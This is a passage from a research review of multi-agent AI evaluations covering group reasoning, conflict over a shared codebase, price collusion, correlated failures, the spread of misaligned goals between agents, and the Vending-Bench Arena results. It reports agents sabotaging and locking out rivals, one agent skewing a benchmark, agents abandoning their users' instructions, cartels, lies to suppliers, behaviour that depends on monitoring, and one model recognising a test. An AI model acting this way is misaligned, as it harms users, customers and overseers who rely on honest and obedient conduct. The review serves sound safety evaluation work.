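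Anthropic says that a group's performance scales with the model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues say that neither a model's scale nor its own reasoning ability reliably predicts how well its groups will do. In their tests, versions of GPT-5 did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67 per cent. The newer models in Anthropic's study come from a single developer, and the trend depends heavily on Mythos 5, which scored 85 per cent while the rest scored below 37. General ability may well help, but something in how Mythos 5 was trained could also be responsible.

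Li and colleagues also found that the discussions go wrong because agents fail to share information. When every agent had to disclose all its information in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently reason well enough once they had the facts. Merely telling agents to share all their information was much less effective, reaching 46.7 per cent with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. In a simple procedure that worked better, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and only later summarise the evidence and vote. GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent this way.

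A score of 17 or 36 per cent therefore depends on both the model and how the agents' discussion is organised. A developer that reports only the score from free discussion may greatly understate what the same agents could do with a better procedure, which is a serious error if the test is meant to establish an upper limit on a dangerous ability.

### Working out which source lies

Full disclosure is less useful when some of the agents are dishonest. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts told it about different but overlapping parts of that world, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. But because the reports overlapped, a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

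The researchers compared each model with two simple rules. The first averages all the reports, including the liar's. The second discards the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it, which is as early as the evidence allows. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the two rules each model recovered, and newer models recovered more. As the liar became more dishonest, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to around 62 per cent.

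The scouts in this experiment were scripts, and the score measures only the one agent that listened to them. Under the classification suggested earlier, the experiment therefore tests an individual-level outcome, even though it had five participants. Using scripts lets the tester set the rate of lying exactly and know that nothing else has changed, but it also makes the liar an easy opponent. A real dishonest agent could tell the truth for weeks and save its lie for the largest order, and several dishonest agents could support one another's stories.

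A more suspicious agent would do better with the lying scout but worse in the hidden-profile task, where it has to believe a single colleague who contradicts the consensus. Anthropic points out that changing only how suspicious an agent is would replace one failure with the other. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can apparently get better at telling the two situations apart. The study's other experiments, on conflicting goals, pricing and uniform behaviour, belong in the next section because they concern what groups tend to do more than what they can do.

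### Groups and single agents at equal cost

Several researchers outside Anthropic have compared groups of agents with single agents on roughly equal budgets, and the results depend on the task. The widest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On average, using a team reduced performance by only 0.3 per cent.

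Results for individual tasks differed widely from the average. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than single agents, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents scored 70 per cent lower than single agents. A single agent could often find a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, while a team that gave each step to a different agent spent most of its effort on messages.

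Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. This seems to count against Anthropic's prediction that coordinated agents will do better than single ones in future, since better models pass that threshold on more and more tasks. But the teams had at most four agents, the models are now old, and the statistical model behind the threshold explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. The threshold is a reasonable argument against adding agents by default, but it is weak evidence of how a team of 45 recent agents would perform.

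Tran and Kiela are even more sceptical of groups. They tested single agents and five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8 per cent of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of group answered 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6 and 42.3 per cent. These questions involve no tools and little that agents could usefully do in parallel, so they are close to a worst case for groups.

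The most favourable results for groups come from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, including formal proofs and writing an exploit for a browser, and counted only the best result. On 10 of the tasks, ten teams of ten agents with a shared forum beat 100 independent agents. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, it did worse than the ten teams.

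They explain the result by approximating the expected best of N attempts as μ + σa, where μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and a grows slowly with N. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For 100 independent agents, a is about 2.5, so the expected best score is 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.5, or about 82. For ten teams of ten, a is about 1.5, and the expected best is about 92. The teams do better despite having fewer attempts because their average is much higher. One team of 100 has only one attempt, so its expected best is just its average score.

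This disagrees with Anthropic's comparison in the core directories, where cooperation brought no clear gain. Much of the difference may come from the outcome measures. Agents in Wang and colleagues' teams often copied a teammate's best solution and improved it, which helps when only the best result counts but not when researchers count different flaws, since a second report of the same flaw adds nothing. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) also had agents look for security flaws, in 600 runs on 20 targets. Independent agents confirmed the flaw most often, in 64.2 per cent of runs, and single agents were the cheapest per confirmed flaw. But each target had only one known flaw, so a group had less work to divide than in Anthropic's 15 projects.

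For safety testing, whether a test understates what agents can do matters more than their average score. On the browser exploit, the best of ten teams scored about 17 per cent higher than the best of 100 independent agents, and Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do. They ran only 10 or 11 teams per task, very few of them large, so the best team size is uncertain. A developer trying to find the most a model can do would have to try several sizes, and Anthropic's single group of 45 may not have been the best way to use 45 agents.

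## Measuring conflict, collusion and the spread of behaviour

To measure how often a group of agents causes harm, and not only whether it can, researchers have to decide what to count. This is harder for a group than for one agent, because a group can reach the right outcome after doing considerable damage along the way.

### Three agents and one codebase

In the August 2026 study described in the previous section, Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could reach, and at first none of them knew about the others. The researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours. They had seen similar behaviour in a real deployment.

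The measured outcome was how the dispute ended:

| Ending | What it required | How common it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | One agent locked the others out | With unsettled disputes, most runs of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer | Some runs |
| Truce | All three agreed to stand down, or agreed on another way to settle it | 98 per cent of runs of Mythos 5 |
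| Not settled | None of the above happened in the time allowed | Dozens of runs of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

The 98 per cent for Mythos 5 is about 118 of 120 runs. But every model, including Mythos 5, quickly took the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents stopped one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised harmful code as a rival's. In some runs of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce.

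A tally of final outcomes can't separate these runs from peaceful ones. Suppose that in one run the agents notice the problem after five minutes and ask a person which language she wants. In another, one agent locks the others out for an hour and a half, customers can't use the program, and then the agent apologises and repairs the damage. Both runs end in a truce, but a company would want to know how long the program was down, how many times agents locked one another out, and whether they removed all the harmful code afterwards. Anthropic does report how long the disputes lasted. Most of those between Opus 4.8 agents or between Mythos agents ended within two hours, which is still long enough to cause damage.

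The truces also differ in who made the decision. In many, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It won, and the losers stopped following their own users' instructions. If the three agents had worked for three different firms, two would have lost a dispute they didn't know about, under rules they hadn't approved.

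A lack of information probably explains how the disputes began. Nobody had told the agents about one another, so a colleague who kept replacing an agent's program looked like an attacker or a fault. On this reading, the agents were more persistent than hostile, and a line in their instructions naming the other two might have prevented most of the fighting. The explanation is less convincing for why the disputes continued, because some agents kept considering force after they had understood the situation. A Mythos Preview agent thought about cutting off two others while noting that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

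Two features of the design also limit what the truces show. The agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out, which a careful company would not give them. All three were also copies of one model, so an agent that proposed a truce was writing to two others that were likely to propose the same thing. A Mythos 5 agent might find it much harder to reach a truce with a Sonnet 4.6 agent. General ability does not guarantee peace either. Anthropic points out that agents that are better at carrying out plans can also use force sooner.

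### When matching prices is collusion

Economists often study price competition with the Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same good and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose three coffee roasters pay 10 for each bag of beans, and 120 cafés will each buy one bag at any price up to 16. If all three roasters charge 16, each sells 40 bags and earns 240. If one cuts its price to 15, it sells all 120 and earns 600. The others then have a reason to charge 14, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to 10 and nobody earns much. If the game is played only once, theory predicts a price at or near cost even with only two sellers.

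Repetition changes this. A roaster that undercuts the others earns 600 once, but if they respond by keeping their prices near 10 from then on, it earns almost nothing afterwards. A roaster that stays at 16 along with the rest has earned 720 after three rounds. With eight roasters each would earn only 90 a round, so it would take seven rounds to overtake the 600. In general, if a seller values a unit of profit in the next round at δ times a unit of profit now, n sellers can sustain the high price by this threat when

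δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight, so collusion should get harder as the number of sellers grows.

Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents, all with the same costs and each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

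The natural outcome measure is how far the price has moved from the competitive level towards the level a cartel would choose. For cost c, price p and cartel price m, this is (p − c)/(m − c). In the example, a price of 13 gives (13 − 10)/(16 − 10), or one half. Anthropic reports that the agents agreed on prices or matched them, but doesn't give a figure like this.

This matters little for the agents with a private channel, because agreeing on a minimum price is collusion by any definition. It matters much more for the agents without one, because matching prices are evidence of collusion only if they are well above cost. Competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging identical prices, so three roasters all charging 10.01 match to the penny just as three charging 16 do.

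Even then, the agents may not be responding to one another. Copies of one model that face the same cost might all add the same mark-up by default. The cafés would pay just as much, but the remedy would be different. A regulator could break up a shared default by requiring sellers to use different models, but this might do little against sellers that follow one another's prices.

A tester can tell these cases apart by taking over one seller and making it charge 14 for one round. Sellers that apply a fixed mark-up will stay at 16. Sellers that compete will undercut 14 and keep lowering their prices. Sellers that collude will probably cut their prices for a while as a punishment, then return to 16. Assad and colleagues could not run this test on the German petrol stations mentioned earlier, but in a testbed it takes one line of code.

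Whether silent matching should count as collusion also depends on why the question is being asked. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and often allows a seller to follow its rivals' published prices. The definition given earlier is wider, and covers silent matching when each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same.

The agents arguably only did what they were asked, since their goal was profit and a cartel is profitable. Repeating the game with an added instruction to obey competition law would help test this. If the agents stopped colluding, the fault would lie more in the original instructions than in the model. But many firms will probably give their pricing agents instructions similar to Anthropic's, and Anderson notes that Claude agents also formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, discussed in the next section.

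### Many agents making the same mistake

The pricing agents may have coordinated easily partly because they were so alike. Anthropic gives other examples of this uniformity. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents that were free to write fiction on any subject gave several stories the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

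One way to measure uniformity is the chance that two agents picked at random made the same choice. For the branch names, that chance is at least (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or 35 per cent, even though the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

A repeated branch name is only a nuisance, but the job-queue experiment shows how the same tendency could do damage. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. At that rate, 22 programs would send about 2.4 million requests in an hour.

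When many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, a context or an environment, the result is a correlated failure. A test of a single agent can't detect the correlation, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5 per cent chance of making some error. Whatever the correlation, five agents will fail on average. If the agents are independent, the number will nearly always be close to five. If they are identical and face the same situation, then 95 times out of 100 none of them fails, and the other five times all of them do. More generally, if any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures among n agents is

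np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where p is each agent's chance of failing. For the 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 7.2.

A mixed population should therefore be safer. Suppose the 100 agents consist of ten copies of each of ten models, and that copies always fail together but different models fail independently. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least ten agents will fail, but the chance that all 100 will is about one in ten trillion. Anthropic did not test a mixed group. It expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, but still to be more alike than people. The assumption that different models fail independently is also optimistic, since developers train their models on much of the same text, and agents from different developers may read the same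 websites or work in the same codebase. Anderson warns that a feature of a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once, even if they have had no contact with each other.

Incentives are a good alternative explanation for the flooded queue. Once other agents are sending 30 requests a second, an agent that sends only a few will rarely get a place, so selfish agents might flood the queue even if they weren't copies of one another. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could replace some of the agents with other models, or with scripts that send few requests, and see whether the rest still flood the queue. The branch names are harder to explain by incentives, but "mvp" is ordinary programmers' shorthand for a first working version, and 30 human programmers with identical instructions might choose the same names more often than one would expect. Anthropic had no human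 group for comparison, and the examples are ones that its researchers happened to notice, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules, such as a limit on requests. It says this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. Its own results give some reason for caution. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate but still settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate. A forum could also enable collusion, since the pricing agents needed one to fix their minimum prices.

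### How far bad behaviour spreads

Agents that begin with different habits can also become alike by influencing one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) links this conformity to misalignment in whole populations of agents. Researchers can measure such influence by giving one agent an unwanted idea or goal and counting how many others adopt it. Whether those agents pass it on also matters, because an idea that stops after one step can't take over a large network.

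In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas that spread because an agent that adopts them tries to convince others. Their first setting was a team of six coding agents, one of which had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send messages. After 30 turns, a language model read the other agents' memory files and scored each agent from 0 to 3. Only agents that scored 3 counted as infected. The four ideologies ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. To find persuasive versions, the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most successful ones.

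Harmless ideas spread in nearly every model. In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 switched from their coding task to working on software for translating sperm whale clicks, and planned to write to whale researchers, although they had no email access. Harmful ideas spread less. Agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 adopted AI supremacy, while those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest, few agents adopted any of the ideologies.

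In the second setting, agents met in pairs along a chain and afterwards kept no memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. If an agent passes the idea to each agent it meets with probability p, the idea will keep spreading as long as agents meet more than 1/p others on average. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that p was 55 per cent for agents that had copied the idea into their standing instructions, so two meetings each would be enough. It was only 17 per cent for agents that had saved the idea in an ordinary file, mostly because they failed to mention it in their next conversation.

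Ideologies often changed as they spread. After several steps, a message about agents' dependence on American civilisation had become a remark about their dependence on Linux. An evaluation that measured only whether something spread would have counted this as a success for the original idea. The messages that survived best contained instructions to copy them word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues made the agents almost completely immune by adding a paragraph to their instructions that warned them about self-spreading patterns of thought. This defence still worked when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome it. Agents were also harder to infect when they had a task to do or when the messages seemed to come from social media. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, the researchers found several attempts to start such a spread but no evidence that any had been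 very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

This conclusion could be wrong in either direction. Many of the agents in the chains could rewrite their own instructions and had little to do except talk to a stranger, which probably made them easier to infect than a busy agent in a company. The infected agents' writing was full of prophecies and science-fiction jargon, so some of them may have been playing a part more than adopting a goal. They mostly wrote files, and only one of 20 AI-supremacy runs led to an attempt to probe the surrounding network. On the other hand, a warning works best against an attack that resembles its description. Anderson suggests that defence may have been easy partly because the ideas that would really spread among agents are hard to simulate.

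*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind of influence that such warnings do not describe. In some models, a preference for a particular three-digit number also makes the model favour something unrelated. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, liking 613 goes with liking lions. The researchers told the first agent in a chain of six to love such a number and to spread this love down the chain. They then asked each agent for its favourite animal, leaving out the few conversations in which anybody had mentioned the animal linked to the number.

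The first agent named the lion 427 times as often as agents that had held no conversation, averaged over ten suitable numbers, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often. But talking about any number changed the answers, so conversations about random numbers are a fairer comparison. Against those, the first agent named the lion about 20 times as often and the sixth about twice as often. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for three of the ten animals.

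The experiment closest to a safety problem used three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Weckbecker and colleagues chose ten "good" numbers that made the model more accurate and ten "bad" numbers that made it less accurate. The largest difference in accuracy between a good number and a bad one was 1.8 percentage points for the first agent and 1.3 for the third. On average, the third agent scored 74.2 per cent after conversations about good numbers and 73.8 per cent after conversations about bad ones, while the model scored 78.7 per cent with neutral instructions and no conversation. The conversation itself therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by over four points, roughly ten times the average effect of the hidden bias. The researchers call the effects modest, and they used small, old models.

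The associations also differ between models, so an agent built on another model could pass on the number 613 without adopting the preference for lions. Using a mix of models would therefore probably weaken this kind of spread considerably. Filtering messages would help much less, because the filter would have to detect the association between 613 and lions.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful or unwanted goal can spread from one agent to another through saved notes, and that this spread is hard to stop. Across 20 scenarios and 11 recent models, they gave one agent a goal of this kind that it could not carry out at the time, then had a second agent with ordinary instructions work with the first agent's notes. The second agent acted on the goal in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in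 18 per cent when they described only the first agent's values. It never did so when the first agent had neutral instructions.

A separate model that checked each note before it was saved reduced successful spread from 71 to 34 per cent in the model and scenario combinations used to compare defences. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11 per cent rather than zero, because agents left notes in ordinary files instead. The checker did better against clearly harmful goals than against those that looked like routine policy, such as softening a user's emails before sending them. In five of eight tests in which later sessions kept adding to the memory, the goal was still effective after 100 unrelated sessions.

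These figures do not show how often the problem would arise by itself, because Das and colleagues searched for instructions that would produce the behaviour and built each scenario to give the second agent an opportunity to act. But the figures do show that "easy to mitigate" fairly describes only open persuasion by a stranger. An agent has much less reason to distrust what looks like its own note from last week than a stranger's request to copy out a manifesto.

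Developers may need to test separately for bad goals that spread between agents during deployment, because an agent can pass its safety tests and pick up a bad goal later. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls this kind of spread the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile. Experiments so far do little to confirm this forecast. Redwood's earlier essay *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that much existing safety work, such as training models to be honest, would also reduce the danger. Researchers are developing an evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute, outlined in *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, that may measure the danger more directly. Testing for such spread became more pressing after incidents in the summer of 2026, described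 in a later section, in which agents in separate test runs influenced one another.

### Resisting influence and accepting correction

Making agents more suspicious of each other can block harmful requests, but it also makes them refuse useful ones. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests from other agents, of which 10 are harmful. A strict rule that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 20% of the useful ones will let through one harmful request and refuse 198 useful ones. A full test of the warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues used would therefore also count how often warned agents reject a teammate's reasonable suggestion.

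Stubbornness has a similar drawback. Having a task protected agents against infection, mostly because they became absorbed in it and forgot to pass the idea on. But agents that kept to their task whatever happened fought over the codebase. The Mythos 5 agents that accepted the result of the tournament were much more peaceful because other agents had persuaded them to abandon their users' instructions. A developer would want agents to give way like this in a dispute over programming languages, but would be alarmed if they did so in a group that was planning an attack.

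The third requirement is that an agent accept correction from the people responsible for it. Anderson worries that training agents to withstand exploitation by other agents may make them hold more firmly to their current goals and so make them less corrigible. He also sees the opposite risk, that training agents to work under an orchestrator may teach them to defer too readily to any group. His evidence comes mainly from incidents and one simulation, so it is too early to say how strong either effect is.

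In principle, an agent could meet all three requirements by treating messages differently according to who sent them and what they ask for. It could follow its principal's corrections, weigh a colleague's arguments, and refuse a stranger's request to rewrite its instructions. This requires better judgement and a reliable way to identify the sender, without which a hostile agent could pose as the principal. Das and colleagues recommend checking whether the current task justifies an action just before the agent takes it. This check would help even when a message appears to come from the agent itself.

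None of the experiments in this section tested all three requirements on the same agents. A developer could do this by exposing one group of agents to a bad influence, an honest disagreement and a correction from a person, and reporting the three results together. A model that resisted the bad influence only because it ignored everybody would do badly on the other two tests.

Complete resistance to influence would be undesirable even if the only goal were to stop bad influence, because infected agents could then not be persuaded to drop a bad idea. In the chain experiment, agents that had received the warning often persuaded infected agents to delete the idea from their instructions. One of the infected agents then wrote itself a new rule to consult other agents whenever it was unsure, which is good advice only as long as those agents are sound.

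## Evaluations repeated with each new model

Most of the experiments described so far ran once, on models that their developers have since replaced. Repeating a test on each new model can show whether behaviour changes between versions. A developer that alters its training to make agents more honest can then find out whether the change worked and whether a later change undid it.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is only useful if the rest of the test stays the same. Suppose agents built on one model fix prices in 6 of 10 runs, and agents built on its successor do so in 3 of 10. The new model may be more honest, or the tester may have reworded the instructions, brought in different rival sellers, given the agents more time to reason, or changed the definition of price-fixing. Chance could also explain the difference. If both models fix prices 45 per cent of the time, the counts from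 two sets of ten runs will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

### Scoring agents among strangers

Two earlier projects tested how agents behave with partners they have never met. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released Melting Pot in 2021 to test agents that learn by trial and error in small video-game worlds. After developers train their agents, Melting Pot places them in games with unfamiliar players that have stopped learning, so every developer's agents face the same players. In a game called Clean Up, players earn points by eating apples, but the apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns no points.

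The score is the average reward of the tested agents, and the other players' rewards don't count. Some games pay more than others, so DeepMind rescaled each result x using the worst and best results for that test:

(x − worst)/(best − worst).

If the tested agents average 30 points, the worst result is 10 and the best is 60, the score is 20/50, or 0.4.

Agents are tested both as visitors in a group of unfamiliar players and as the majority. In a game where food depends on a clean river, a selfish agent does well as the only visitor among players that clean it. When most of the players are selfish, the river stays dirty and nobody eats. Testing agents in both roles therefore limits how much they can gain just by exploiting others.

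DeepMind extended Melting Pot to more than 50 games in 2022, and the Cooperative AI Foundation helped run a contest on it at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. But an agent that receives pixels as input and presses buttons has little in common with one built on a language model. The 2024 contest used DeepMind's Concordia library instead. Entrants wrote the software that handled an agent's memory and planning. Another language model acted as game master and narrated what happened when agents tried to agree on a pub, haggle over fruit or organise a strike.

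The organisers scored agents on the payoffs they earned across different scenarios and partners, including ones the entrants had not seen. In a 2025 paper on the results, Smith and colleagues found that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably in new situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

Neither project seems to have become a regular test of commercial models. Anderson's survey of system cards mentions no results from either. Vending-Bench Arena comes closest to being such a test.

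### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, began with a test for one agent at a time. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has a year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The score is its final bank balance, usually averaged over five runs. Each run covers many millions of tokens, according to a description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

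The second version made the business harder to run, because suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt and deliveries may arrive late. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an agent built on GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before getting an order specification, then learned that the supplier had closed. The agent also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

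In the Arena, several models each run a machine at the same location, where customers almost always pick the cheapest option. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AI systems, but human names conceal which model runs each machine. Agents can also report unfair behaviour to the management with a tool called report_agent.

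The Arena score is again the final balance. Forming a cartel or lying to a supplier doesn't directly lower the score, so Andon Labs reports misconduct separately, using the agents' messages and written reasoning. At different times it has reported how many runs contained a cartel, which agent proposed the cartel, how often agents broke agreements, and what kinds of lies they told.

These counts measure different things. A proposal to fix prices is an individual-level outcome because one agent can make it whatever the others do, while a working cartel is a system-level outcome because another agent must also accept. The most direct measure of harm would be how much extra customers paid. Andon Labs gives examples of price rises, but its published balances don't show how much money came from overcharging and how much from buying stock cheaply.

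### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2

The first public report of misconduct in the Arena came in February 2026 and concerned Claude Opus 4.6. The table covers the Claude models because Andon Labs has tested them most consistently.

| Date in 2026 | New Claude model | Named Arena rivals | Main findings on conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Organised a cartel; sent rivals to expensive suppliers |
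| Spring | Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | – | Cartels, lies about refunds, control of a rival's supplies |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Still fixed prices, but less often; no other deception found |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Proposed every cartel in five runs; lied to a supplier |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Broke 11 truces; invented supplier bids |
| 24 September | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No collusion; all three models deceived suppliers |
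| 15 November (press report) | Fable 5.2 | None (single-player test) | Recognised the test and recalled a paper about it |

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59 on the single-player test, a record at the time. In the Arena, it got its rivals to coordinate prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism adds that the model directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. It sold chocolate bars at a considerable mark-up to rivals who were desperate for stock.

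The next two models behaved similarly. Opus 4.8 seemed to be an improvement, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It still joined cartels, and in one run it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent after agreeing to collude. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they broke the agreement. But Andon Labs did not find it lying about refunds or using supplies to control a competitor, both of which it had seen in the three earlier models.

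Even this better behaviour seemed to depend partly on the risk of punishment. Before one agreement, an Opus 4.8 agent considered whether another agent might report it, then decided the rules allowed price coordination. In another case, the model declined because it considered collusion "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons for refusing. Written reasoning does not always show what caused a decision, but an agent that refuses only when it expects punishment may behave much worse when it is not monitored.

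Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier behaviour. One Fable 5 agent planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Another invented a cheaper quote from a rival distributor. In one run, an agent ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

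Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in its five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. Whether a cartel formed therefore depended on the other models in the market, so Fable 5 could make the same number of proposals among GPT-5.5 agents and never form one.

Andon Labs then ran 24 more games in its internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 games, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive but far from conclusive, because an exact test gives roughly a one in ten chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models are equally likely to form cartels.

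Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs says its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's after allowing for this. If that rate is a share of all emails, Fable 5 sent over twelve times as many emails about coordination.

Opus 5 topped the single-player table in July but came second in the Arena. TechFeed gives balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on Andon Labs' account of the six Arena runs. Refunds to customers came to only $8.54.

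The 11 truces are an awkward measure of honesty because a model that never makes promises can't break any. A more useful figure would be the share of its own truces that each model broke. If a truce was an agreement to stop undercutting one another, breaking it also made drinks cheaper, so Opus 5 would have been dishonest with its rivals but helpful to customers.

Collusion had disappeared from the Arena by September, at least for one round. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about previously agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

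In the latest result, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the single-player test. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model recognised that it was in a test and recalled from a paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices. This is little evidence of how Fable 5.2 would treat rivals in the Arena, but it shows a drawback of repeating a public test, since later models may learn about the test in training.

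### Why the findings do not form a trend

Claude's rivals changed between rounds, and an agent's conduct depends partly on how its rivals behave. The evidence in the table is therefore too uneven to conclude that Claude got better in May, worse in the summer and better again in September. The May and June rounds are the most comparable, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took part in both. None of the three models named in July took part in September.

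The three September models also had higher balances, averaging about $26,550, roughly 50 per cent more than in July, although they didn't collude. Repeated broken truces may have caused price wars in July, or the September models may have been better at running a business or found cheaper suppliers. No model took part in both months, so the balances aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

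The number of runs is small throughout. If agents colluded in 30 per cent of games, a set of four games would contain no collusion about a quarter of the time. The single-player balances are uncertain too. Andon Labs reports an average of $11,181.87 for Opus 5, with a margin of $2,094, and $10,936.76 for Opus 4.7, with a margin of $1,181. The $245 difference is much smaller than either margin.

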